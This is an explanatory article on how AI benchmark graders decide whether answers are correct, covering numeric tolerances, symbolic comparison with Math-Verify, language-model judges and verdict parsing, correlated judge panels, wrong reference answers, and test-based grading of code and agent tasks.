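$$|a - r| \le \max\big(\tau_{\text{rel}} \cdot \max(|a|, |r|),\ \tau_{\text{abs}}\big)$$

The relative tolerance τ_rel scales with the size of the numbers, while the absolute tolerance τ_abs is fixed. The sample code sets both to one millionth. *TinyV* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 85.71 when the reference is 600/7. The difference is about 0.005%, so a relative tolerance of one ten-thousandth accepts the answer and one of a millionth rejects it. Whether it should pass depends on whether the question asked for an exact value. An absolute tolerance of one millionth is too loose for tiny numbers. Planck's constant is about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ in standard units, so an answer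 of zero falls within the tolerance. NVIDIA therefore advises choosing tolerances based on each task's units and precision.

Some graders add a rule for percentages. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* also accepts the reference answer multiplied or divided by 100, so 50 can match 0.5. On the duck problem, where the answer is $18, it would accept $0.18 and $1,800.

For symbolic equivalence, the grader converts both answers to algebraic expressions and checks whether their difference simplifies to zero. For example, x(x + 1) and x² + x are different strings, but

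$$x(x+1) - (x^2 + x) = 0$$

Graders usually use SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to check whether two expressions are equivalent. Simplifying the expressions can take very long or never finish, so graders need a time limit. The method also ignores the form of an answer. If a question asks the model to expand x(x + 1), a model that repeats the expression unchanged is marked correct. Some graders therefore restrict the form. For example, cobi-inc's *math grader* requires fractions in reduced form, so it would reject 2/4 when the correct answer is 1/2. This is a false negative unless the question asked for the simplest form.

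Symbolic comparison can also fail when the information needed to match two answers is in the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a problem asks for an angle, the reference answer is π/4 and the model answers 45°. These are the same angle, but a grader that drops the degree sign compares 45 with about 0.785.

### How Math-Verify compares answers

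Many evaluations of mathematics now use Math-Verify, an open-source library. It does both the parsing and the grading, in three steps that Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* describes:

1. **Extract.** The library tries search patterns in order, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches several times, it tries the last match first. It keeps the first match that it can convert to an expression.
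2. **Convert.** It cleans up the text, for example by removing units and repairing a fraction with missing brackets, and turns the result into a SymPy object.
3. **Compare.** It starts with cheap checks, such as whether the strings are the same. If those fail, it compares numerical values and then tries to simplify the difference to zero. Sets, intervals, matrices and inequalities have their own rules.

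If a boxed answer contains notation that the library can't convert, the search continues and may pick up a number from elsewhere in the reply. A conversion problem can therefore look like an extraction error.

The third step works differently for each type of answer:

| Type | Reference | Reply | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1/3 | 0.333333 | Are the values equal to the chosen precision? |
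| Interval | (0, 1/2) | (0, 0.5) | Are the endpoints equal, and is each one included or excluded in both? |
| Set | {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | After working out the union, do both sets have the same elements? |
| Matrix | A row with 1/2 and 3 | A row with 0.5 and 3 | Do the matrices have the same shape and equal entries? |

Converting an answer sometimes requires guessing what its notation means. "(1, 2)" can be a point or an open interval, and a list can be an unordered set or an ordered sequence. Libraries resolve this differently. Another grader, documented in hkust-nlp's *(Math) Evalution*, has an option that makes {1,2} equal to {2,1}, and it also counts a column of the numbers 1 and 2 as equal to "1,2".

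Removing information during conversion can cause false positives. Math-Verify turns "10 cm" into 10, which helps when the reference omits the unit. But "10 m" would also become 10 and match a reference of 10 cm.

Which rule applies can also depend on the installed software. A grader for competition mathematics in a library from PyTorch uses symbolic comparison if Math-Verify is installed, and otherwise compares strings after removing spaces at the ends. Two people could therefore run the same evaluation code on the same replies and get different scores.

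### Re-evaluating 3,751 models

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the mathematics grader on its Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. The mathematics test used the 1,324 hardest problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that scores rose by an average of 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points.

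Some models' scores changed much more than the average. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and some models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra subsets. Nvidia's AceMath models came to dominate the top 20 in mathematics, with models derived from Qwen below them. The four best models on the overall leaderboard, which also counted other benchmarks, kept their places, but many others moved up by 200 places or more.

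The old grader also used SymPy, so the change wasn't simply from string matching to algebra. It expected replies to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct.", the wording used in the five worked examples in the prompt. Hugging Face lists failures at each of the three steps:

| Step | Example | Old grader's result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's 1/9" | No answer |
| Extraction | "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars" | No answer |
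| Conversion | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 |
| Conversion | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | No answer |
| Comparison | 0.333333 for 1/3 | Not equal |
| Comparison | k = 1 for 1 | Not equal |

Hugging Face gives some causes but doesn't say how many of the 61 problems each step accounts for. DeepSeek models usually put their answers in a LaTeX box, which the old grader couldn't read, so their gain came mainly from parsing. The largest average gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93). Hugging Face believes this is because many answers there are sets or matrices, which suggests that the gains came from conversion and comparison. Measuring the split would require regrading the same replies with the old extraction and the new comparison.

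The new scores could include some false positives, and Hugging Face doesn't report checking the verdicts by hand. But in later tests on other replies, Math-Verify rarely accepted a wrong answer.

### How often do the rules fail?

Precision and recall measure a grader's two kinds of error separately. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so false positives lower it. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, so false negatives lower it.

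Huang and colleagues measured both for three graders on replies from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. They used GPT-4o's labels as the reference for which replies were correct. Two people checked a sample of 1,000 labels and agreed with nearly all of them. The table gives each grader's recall on four mathematics datasets and on WebInstruct-Verified, a set of general science questions.

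| Grader | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.98 everywhere, so an answer the graders accepted was almost certainly correct. Average recall on mathematics ranged from 0.86 for the verl grader, which mostly compares strings, to 0.93 for Math-Verify. On the science questions, whose answers take more varied forms, two of the three graders rejected more than half of the correct replies.

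Rule-based graders also had lower recall on replies from stronger models. It averaged 0.92 for the two reasoning models, well below the figure for the weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only strong models solve and whose answers are harder to compare. By rejecting some of these correct answers, a rule-based grader can understate a strong model's lead.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on 750 replies from three models to 250 problems, which Xu and colleagues had selected because their answers are hard to check. verl's basic grader recognised only 10.1% of the correct replies, compared with 38.6% for Math-Verify's own functions called directly and 68.4% for a verl module built on the same library. All three accepted few wrong answers. Because the problems were chosen for being hard to check, these figures are a poor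 guide to recall on ordinary benchmarks, but the gap between the last two shows that recall can depend heavily on how a library is set up.

The most widely quoted figure on correct answers that rule-based graders reject comes from *TinyV*. Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each. Two language models then checked the 226,000 boxed replies that Prime Verifier, a rule-based grader, had marked wrong. Both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. People reviewed 200 of these and disagreed with the models on one.

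The 38.5% is a share of the *rejected* replies, although the abstract of *TinyV* describes it as over 38% of the model's responses. The model wrote about a million replies in total, so the 87,000 are less than 9% of them. The share among rejected replies also depends on how often the model makes mistakes. If it rarely does, most of the few replies that a grader rejects may be correct, even if the grader's recall is high.

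Xu and colleagues then had one of the two judging models sort the errors by type. Natural language in the answer or the reference was the most common cause, followed by formatting and then notation. These are some of their examples:

| Reference | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Any odd number of participants | odd |
| 16, 3, 1, 1 | w = 16, d = 3, a = 1, b = 1 |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 |
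| 1.27% | 1.3% |

The first four pairs are equivalent in context. The last is equivalent only if the question allows rounding, so whether a few of the "false negatives" count as errors may depend on how strict the reader is.

### Testing graders with rewritten answers

A grader can be tested without any model replies. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that keep the meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction with a different LaTeX command. Each rewrite is equivalent to the original by construction, so any rejection is a false negative and nobody has to label the answers. Xin also created wrong answers, for example by adding one to a number. The audit covers 307,420 verdicts from four grader configurations.

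| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Cascade: string, then number, then SymPy | 87.3% | No verdict on unreduced fractions |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Both accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop followed, although the library is documented as cleaning up spaces and dots.

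The ranking of the four configurations needs some care because Xin scored each one only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle, which left 22,953 rewrites for one and 31,266 for two others. The string normalizer came first partly because its score leaves out sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. The cascade crashed on 12.7% of the rewrites and was right on all the rest, so its score depends on how the harness counts a missing verdict.

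Xin concludes that graders fail mostly on untidy text, not difficult mathematics, because spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures. But that share also depends on the mix of tests. About half of them changed spaces or punctuation, and far fewer rewrote sets. The configuration rejected the two kinds at almost the same rate, 37.2% and 37.5%. Real replies have a different mix, which may be why *TinyV* found natural language to be the main cause of failures. Xin does not estimate how much these errors change any model's benchmark score.

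A harness can still easily remove many of these errors by deleting spaces and full stops at the end of an answer before grading it. Evaluators often use a language model for the harder cases. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), for instance, a rule-based grader first checks the replies to two mathematics benchmarks, and a model judges only those the rules can't resolve.

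### Why 10,001 can pass for 10,000

Rule-based graders accept few wrong answers, but Xin found one fault that causes wrong answers to be accepted systematically. The cascade accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was below 10,000.

The cause is the cascade's relative tolerance of one ten-thousandth. An answer that is off by one passes if the permitted difference is at least one:

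$$10^{-4} \cdot |r| \ge 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad |r| \ge 10{,}000$$

In Xin's test, 206 of the 1,287 off-by-one answers had a reference that large, so the overall false positive rate was 16.0%. This rate would be misleading for other benchmarks because it depends on how large the answers are. The fault would hardly ever appear on GSM8K, where most answers are small, but it could affect nearly every item in a set of counting problems with large answers, where being off by one is a typical mistake.

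With a relative tolerance of τ, the fault starts at 1/τ. That is one million for NVIDIA's sample setting and 100 for the 1% margin in the sample Inspect grader from the first section. The 1% margin would also accept 1789 when the correct year is 1776, since the two are 13 years apart and 1% of 1776 is more than 17.

According to a comment in inclusionAI's grading code, the relative tolerance strongly affects results on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), two people checked a grader's verdicts on 100 valid and 100 invalid outputs. The grader had wrongly accepted two altered circuit outputs because their values differed from the reference by one unit, which was within the relative tolerance.

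A grader can avoid this by requiring an exact match whenever the reference is a whole number, or by rounding to a fixed number of decimal places. CAMEL-AI's `camel.verifiers.math` verifier, which uses Math-Verify, rounds to six places by default. Both of Xin's Math-Verify configurations rejected every off-by-one answer. Rounding can instead match very small numbers that differ, since 0.0000001 and 0.0000003 both become zero at six decimal places.

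### When the reference answer is wrong

Every rule so far works only if the reference answer is correct. If it isn't, an accurate grader marks correct replies as wrong and gives a point to any model that gives the same wrong answer. Better parsing or a looser comparison can't fix this.

MMLU is the best-known example of a benchmark with wrong reference answers. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 of its questions by hand and released the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. These counts include unclear questions and questions with more than one right answer, as well as wrong references. A model that knew every answer would therefore probably score a few points below 100%. Small differences between top models may reflect which of them more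 often match the answer key on faulty questions, perhaps because they saw the benchmark during training.

Other datasets have higher error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and wrong labels for about 20% of PRM800K, which marks steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. In a sample of tasks that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

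They also describe a study in which researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately false training labels. Of these answers, 16.4% were actually correct. Some had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete and others because the comparison rule missed an equivalent answer, and it's impossible to tell which from the verdict alone.

Newer and harder benchmarks have the problem too, since few people can check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, now has a revised version, HLE-Verified, which sorts the questions into verified, revised and uncertain. *Theoria* (2026) tested a system for checking informal reasoning on a sample from the cleanest part of HLE-Verified. The system certified 105 answers as correct. In mathematics, 68 of the 73 certified answers matched the reference. *Theoria* argues that the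 mismatches came from differences in convention, extraction or interpretation, and that all 105 answers are defensible. This is the most favourable reading of the system's own results. Comparing the answers with the reference can't confirm or refute it, because the reference itself is in dispute, so someone who knows the subject has to work through those questions again.

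## How accurate are language models as graders?

A language model can usually recognize that "odd" and "any odd number of participants" are the same answer, which a rule-based grader often can't. Many harnesses therefore use a model to grade either every reply or only those that a rule-based grader rejects. The model can still be wrong, and it writes its verdict as text, so the harness needs a second parser to extract the verdict.

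### From reply to verdict

For the duck problem, where the reference answer is $18, grading with a model works like this:

1. The harness fills a template with the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply. It can include the whole reply or only the answer that the first parser extracted.
2. The template also contains instructions. They tell the grader what counts as a match, such as whether "eighteen dollars" is acceptable, and how to write the verdict.
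3. The grader writes its output. Some graders write a single word, while reasoning models usually discuss the reply first.
4. The verdict parser searches this output for a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect".
5. The harness turns the label into a number, usually 1 or 0, and includes it in the average.

Some graders use a third label besides correct and incorrect. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "invalid" for replies that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer, and for questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer. General-purpose models recognised these cases much less reliably than correct and incorrect replies. A harness shouldn't treat all invalid items alike, because the tested model is responsible for a refusal but not for a wrong reference answer.

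If a task has no single right answer, the grader can use a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one. For the duck problem, a rubric might give one point for finding that nine eggs are left and another for multiplying by $2. Each criterion needs its own verdict, which could be wrong or unreadable. Gupta and Joshi point out that a badly specified criterion can also cause errors, even if the grader applies it correctly.

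Showing the grader the whole reply, rather than only the final answer, helps a little. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, answered the questions, and experts judged 45% of its replies correct. The 9-billion-parameter version of xVerify, a family of small models trained on GPT-4o's verdicts to grade answers, was right on 89.07% of items when it saw only the boxed answer and on 90.96% when it saw the whole reply. The replies averaged 4,553 tokens, so the 1.9-point gain required reading far more text.

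The whole reply can show what the w in "w = 16" stands for, but it also contains answers that the model considered and dropped. The experts marked a reply wrong if the model reached the right result and then gave a different final answer. A grader that sees the reasoning may give credit for such a reply.

### When the verdict parser fails

Even if the tested model gets the duck problem right and the grader marks its answer correct, the harness can still record a zero if the verdict parser can't read the grader's output. The table shows how three simple, case-insensitive parsers handle four possible grader outputs.

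| Grader's output | "correct" anywhere, otherwise incorrect | Whole output is "correct", otherwise incorrect | Last line is "correct" or "incorrect", otherwise no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "correct" | correct | correct | correct |
| A sentence of explanation, then "correct" on a new line | correct | incorrect | correct |
| "incorrect" | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| "The reply gives 18, and the reference" (cut off) | incorrect | incorrect | no verdict |

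The first parser accepts the third output because the word "incorrect" contains "correct". The second works with a grader that writes one word, but it would fail with a newer model that writes an explanation first. Neither would produce an error message. Only the third parser distinguishes a missing verdict from a negative one.

Li and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They ran each grader with two limits on its output, 8 tokens and about 4,000. These are the accuracies for graders that saw the whole reply:

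| Grader | Limit of 8 tokens | Limit of about 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 88.77% | 88.64% |
| xVerify, 9 billion parameters | 90.96% | 90.86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.10% | 84.75% |
| Qwen3-14B | No valid verdicts | 91.11% |
| Qwen3-32B | No valid verdicts | 84.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | No valid verdicts | 81.85% |

Qwen3-14B was the most accurate grader in the table with the longer token limit, but it gave no usable verdicts with the 8-token limit because reasoning models don't reach a verdict that early. If a harness had counted the missing verdicts as "incorrect", QwQ-32B, the model being graded, would have scored 0% instead of 45%. The grader would still have appeared to be 55% accurate, because 55% of the replies were wrong.

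A score of 0% would probably lead someone to check the log, but smaller losses are easy to miss. If a 4,000-token limit cuts off 3% of the gradings, the tested model loses at most three points, probably mostly on hard items that the grader discusses at length. Harnesses can avoid this by leaving items with cut-off gradings unscored, as Inspect does, and by reporting how many there were.

Another option is to assign a label at random, as Kohli (2026) did for 28 unreadable outputs in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. This favours neither label, and it made little difference there because fewer than 0.1% of outputs were unreadable. If more outputs were unreadable, many of the recorded verdicts would be random.

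### Measured error rates

Some of the worst published figures for a model grader come from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. According to Gupta and Joshi, the grader accepted 33.6% of wrong replies to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong replies and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi describe the model only as "an LLM verifier", so these figures don't show how well any particular model grades.

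Other tests report accuracy, which depends on the mix of correct and wrong replies. If 45% of the replies were correct, as in *VerifyBench*, a grader with these error rates would have an accuracy of

$$0.45 \times (1-0.162) + 0.55 \times (1-0.336) \approx 0.742$$

The general-purpose models that Li and colleagues tested did better. With the whole reply and the longer limit, their accuracy ranged from 77.07% to 91.11%. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the MATH-500 grader was weak. All the graders used xVerify's prompt, which probably gave the xVerify models an advantage.

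Liu and colleagues built a harder test, VerifierBench, which is easy to confuse with *VerifyBench*. They started with more than 1.3 million replies from over 50 models and removed those that were easy to grade:

1. Three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes graded every reply, with Math-Verify as an additional grader on some mathematics datasets. If all the graders agreed, the reply was dropped.
2. DeepSeek-V3 graded the remaining replies with several different prompts. Replies on which its verdicts agreed went into a pool of training data.
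3. People labelled the replies that were still in dispute, and most of the useful ones went into the test set.

The table shows accuracy averaged over four subject areas, and on mathematics alone. It counts invalid replies as incorrect.

| Grader | Average | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 69.4% |
| xVerify, 8 billion parameters | 80.8% | 64.3% |
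| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 66.6% |
| CompassVerifier, 7 billion parameters | 87.5% | 79.4% |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion parameters | 90.8% | 84.1% |

About 37% of the replies in the test set are correct, so a grader that always answered "incorrect" would be right about 63% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B scored lower than that, partly because Liu and colleagues built the test set from replies on which graders, including Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3, disagreed. When graders disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so this selection lowers the scores of the models used for filtering. These accuracies therefore apply to disputed replies, and the same graders would make fewer mistakes on ordinary ones.

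Liu and colleagues trained their own grader, CompassVerifier, partly on replies from the same collection. On hard cases from another research group, its 32-billion-parameter version scored 89.7%, compared with 83.2% for xVerify's 8-billion-parameter version and 81.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Its lead over DeepSeek-V3 was 7.9 points on these cases and 11.7 on VerifierBench, so special training seems to help, but by less than the first table suggests.

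The graders also had to give their VerifierBench verdicts without reasoning first. Qwen3-14B scored 73.3% this way, and 91.11% on *VerifyBench*, where it could reason about the replies. Some of that gap comes from VerifierBench's harder items, but these two results aren't enough to tell how much.

Newer general-purpose models seem to grade better. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 4.7 points on VerifierBench. Size predicts grading accuracy less reliably, since Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-32B by more than six points in the test by Li and colleagues. The general-purpose models in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may make fewer errors.

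### A model as the second grader

Huang and colleagues tested how well language models regrade mathematics replies that Math-Verify had not accepted. On average, about 17% of these replies were correct.

| Second grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.78 |
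| general-verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.86 |

A recall of 0.51 means that Qwen2.5-7B accepted about half of the correct answers that the rules had missed. Math-Verify accepted about 93% of all correct replies, so accepting half of the rest adds three or four points to overall recall. Huang and colleagues measured a similar gain of about three points for the combined grader, whose precision stayed above 98%. A small model alone could have lower recall than the combination, because excessive reasoning sometimes led it to reject simple matches that the rules accepted.

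Which grader is best depends on the test. The general-verifier model, another small model trained to grade, had the highest recall here, but in *VerifyBench* its accuracy was 79.01%, well below xVerify's. The labels may also have favoured xVerify in this comparison, because GPT-4o produced the labels as well as the verdicts xVerify was trained on.

### Agreement with people

When Huang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against human judgements, Cohen's kappa was 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

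$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If half the replies were correct, p_e would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.93 would mean agreement on 96.5% of the items.

By contrast, GPT-4o was right on only 63.9% of VerifierBench's mathematics items. The prompts and exact model versions may have differed, but the main reason for the lower score is probably that VerifierBench's sample contained disputed replies rather than ordinary ones. Agreement on ordinary replies is more useful for estimating the error in a benchmark score, provided that the sample comes from that benchmark. A test on disputed replies is better for choosing between graders because it reveals their differences.

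In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), human reviewers found one real grading error among 199 answerable questions. The error rate may be higher for questions with long formulas or several parts. Agreement scores between the experts who labelled *VerifyBench* ranged from 0.88 to 0.92, so some of a grader's apparent errors may be cases on which experts would disagree.

### Why graders make mistakes

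A grader that sees the question may solve it and compare the reply with its own answer instead of the reference. In the duck problem, it might leave out the muffins, get $26 and reject a correct reply of $18. If the reference is wrong, ignoring it can produce the right verdict, but the score then depends partly on the grader's knowledge, and the evaluator can't tell for which items.

A grader has to rely on its own judgement if it has no reference answer or doesn't use the one it is given. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a grader without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct replies to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of correct replies to the hardest quarter. The share of wrong replies it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote the replies got stronger, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes are more convincing.

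Graders also do worse on hard items when they check an answer against a reference. Gupta and Joshi report that general-purpose models lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy on such items and the best systems about 8. The answers to hard problems are often long formulas, and the grader has to do some algebra to see whether two formulas are equal. When Liu and colleagues added training examples with formulas written in different ways, the accuracy of CompassVerifier's 7-billion-parameter version rose from 84.0% to 86.7%.

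Another common fault is leniency. The MATH-500 grader accepted wrong replies at twice the rate at which it rejected correct ones, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that model graders generally tend to accept replies. Liu and colleagues found that graders can be too lenient about conceptual errors in fluent replies. Some graders accept replies with no content. But in one test AceMath-7B-RM was too strict, accepting only 2.0% of wrong replies and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Because graders can err in either direction, an evaluator can't just subtract a few points to correct for leniency.

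Partial answers are a particular risk. If the reference is "16, 3, 1, 1" and the reply gives 16, 3 and 1, the grader has to compare the items one by one to notice the missing 1. Apart from CompassVerifier, none of the similar-sized graders that Liu and colleagues compared had an F1 above 40 out of 100 on sequence answers. F1 combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show whether the graders were too lenient or too strict.

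Sometimes a grader can tell how strict to be only from the question. If the reference lists several acceptable answers, a reply that gives one of them is correct, but a grader may mark it wrong for omitting the others. Like symbolic comparison, model graders tend to accept any equivalent expression even when the question asks for the simplest form. Both errors are among the more than 30 patterns that Liu and colleagues compiled from their annotators' explanations.

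The grading prompt can change the result as much as the choice of model. On the other group's hard cases, Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.5% with Liu and colleagues' prompt and about 15 points less with the prompt that came with the test. DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 3.2 points with the same change. The xVerify models couldn't follow the instructions in the test's prompt, so they have no score with it. Liu and colleagues also could not find one prompt that worked for all their datasets, and a set of Chinese factual questions needed prompts in Chinese.

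Two scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if the same grader version produced them with the same grading prompt. If a company updates a grader model without changing its name, a tested model's score can change even if its replies are identical.

### Why nine graders can count as two

An evaluator who doesn't trust a single grader can use several and take the majority verdict. This works well if the graders make different mistakes, but it can't correct mistakes they all make.

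Kohli measured this with nine models from seven developers, using a simpler task than grading against a reference. Each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. 100 people had already judged each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

Kohli recorded which of 1,000 items each model got wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of models. The average correlation, φ̄, was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

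$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}} = \frac{9}{1+8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Nine judges would count as nine votes if they were uncorrelated and as one if they were perfectly correlated. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/φ̄, or about 2.6 here. Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes, so the other four added only 0.22.

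The results were similar on two related datasets, one of which asks which of two explanations fits a story better:

| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

In a simulation for MNLI, nine judges with the same individual error patterns as the real panel, but independent mistakes, reached about 94% accuracy. The real panel scored 22 points lower and was not meaningfully more accurate than its best member, though an evaluator needs labelled items to identify that member.

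People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers. But this explains only part of the correlation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. In a separate test, where the models picked the better of two replies and the right choice was known, the panel was worth 1.99 independent votes.

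Choosing models from different developers made little difference. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.603. Letting the models reason first raised the average correlation to 0.456. Kohli also tried giving more accurate models more weight and estimating each model's error rates from the pattern of votes. The best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one.

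Kohli didn't test whether graders' errors become more or less correlated when they share a reference answer. A wrong reference or an ambiguous question can mislead all of them at once. Correlated errors may also affect VerifierBench. Liu and colleagues treated a reply as easy to grade and removed it from the test if three models from the same family agreed on it, but the models could have agreed on a wrong verdict.

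Agreement between graders is weak evidence that a verdict is right. On MNLI, all nine models gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. Disagreement is still a useful warning, because the majority label was right on only 63.1% of the other 681 items. An evaluator with limited time can start with the disputed items, but needs to sample the unanimous ones as well.

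## How do tests grade code and agent tasks, and where do they err?

When a benchmark asks for a program, the harness can run it and test its behaviour. This avoids most of graders' problems with wording, because two programs that look different can pass the same tests. But tests check only part of a program's behaviour, and some check for things that aren't in the task description.

### What the parser extracts and the grader runs

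The harness goes through the same stages for code and for *agents*, which are models that work in many steps with tools. The parser just extracts something other than a short answer:

| Task | What the parser extracts | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| Write a function | A block of code from the reply | Runs the function on chosen inputs and checks the outputs |
| Fix a fault in a software project | A patch, which lists the changed lines | Applies the patch and runs the project's tests |
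| Change a database or website | The final state of the environment | Compares this state with the expected one |
| Prove a theorem in a formal language | A file with the proof | Runs a proof checker |

Parsing can still fail. If a reply has the function in one code block and an example call in a later one, a parser that takes the last block gets only the call, and every test fails. As with a model grader, the harness also needs a second parser, in this case to find the results in the testing software's log. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recommends saving the name and result of every test, so that skipped tests and parser errors aren't mistaken for successes. It also describes an early experiment on repairing PHP, a programming language, in which the repaired software was used to help grade its own tests.

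Comparing states can also pass incorrect work or fail correct work. Suppose an agent has to cancel one customer's order. If the grader checks only that this order is cancelled, an agent that cancels every order passes. If the grader compares the whole database with a saved copy, a correct agent can fail because it wrote a different note in the "reason" field.

### Both errors on one small function

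Suppose a task reads: "Write a function `income(eggs, used, price)` that returns what Janet earns from the eggs she has left. If she has none left, return 0." The benchmark's own solution happens to calculate the remaining eggs in a helper function called `eggs_left`. Here are three possible sets of tests:

- **Weak:** `income(16, 7, 2)` must return 18.
- **Better:** In addition, `income(5, 7, 2)` must return 0.
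- **Too strict:** In addition, `eggs_left(16, 7)` must return 9.

| Program | Weak | Better | Too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return max(eggs - used, 0) * price` | correct | correct | false negative |
| The same calculation, with a helper called `eggs_left` | correct | correct | correct |
| `return (eggs - used) * price` | false positive | wrong, as it should be | wrong, as it should be |
| `return 18` | false positive | wrong, as it should be | wrong, as it should be |

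The third program returns −4 when Janet needs seven eggs and has only five, but the weak test doesn't cover that case. The first program meets every requirement in the task but fails the strict tests because they require `eggs_left`, which the task didn't mention.

A common measure of test quality is *coverage*, the share of the code's lines that the tests run. It would not have helped here, because the weak test runs every line of the third program and still misses the fault. Wu and colleagues similarly note that a test can run a line changed by a patch without checking its result.

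### Extended tests for HumanEval

Weak tests can inflate scores on code benchmarks. In 2023, a project called EvalPlus gave HumanEval, a 2021 benchmark of short Python functions, 80 times as many tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered models' pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes) by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k.

Extra tests can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a similar benchmark, in which the original tests accepted 15.30% of the programs that extended tests rejected. The researchers inspected such programs and found that only about half were faulty.

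### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real faults in larger projects. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) in one of 12 open-source Python projects, together with the *pull request*, or proposed code change, that resolved it. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix. It doesn't see the tests, of which there are two kinds:

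- Some tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
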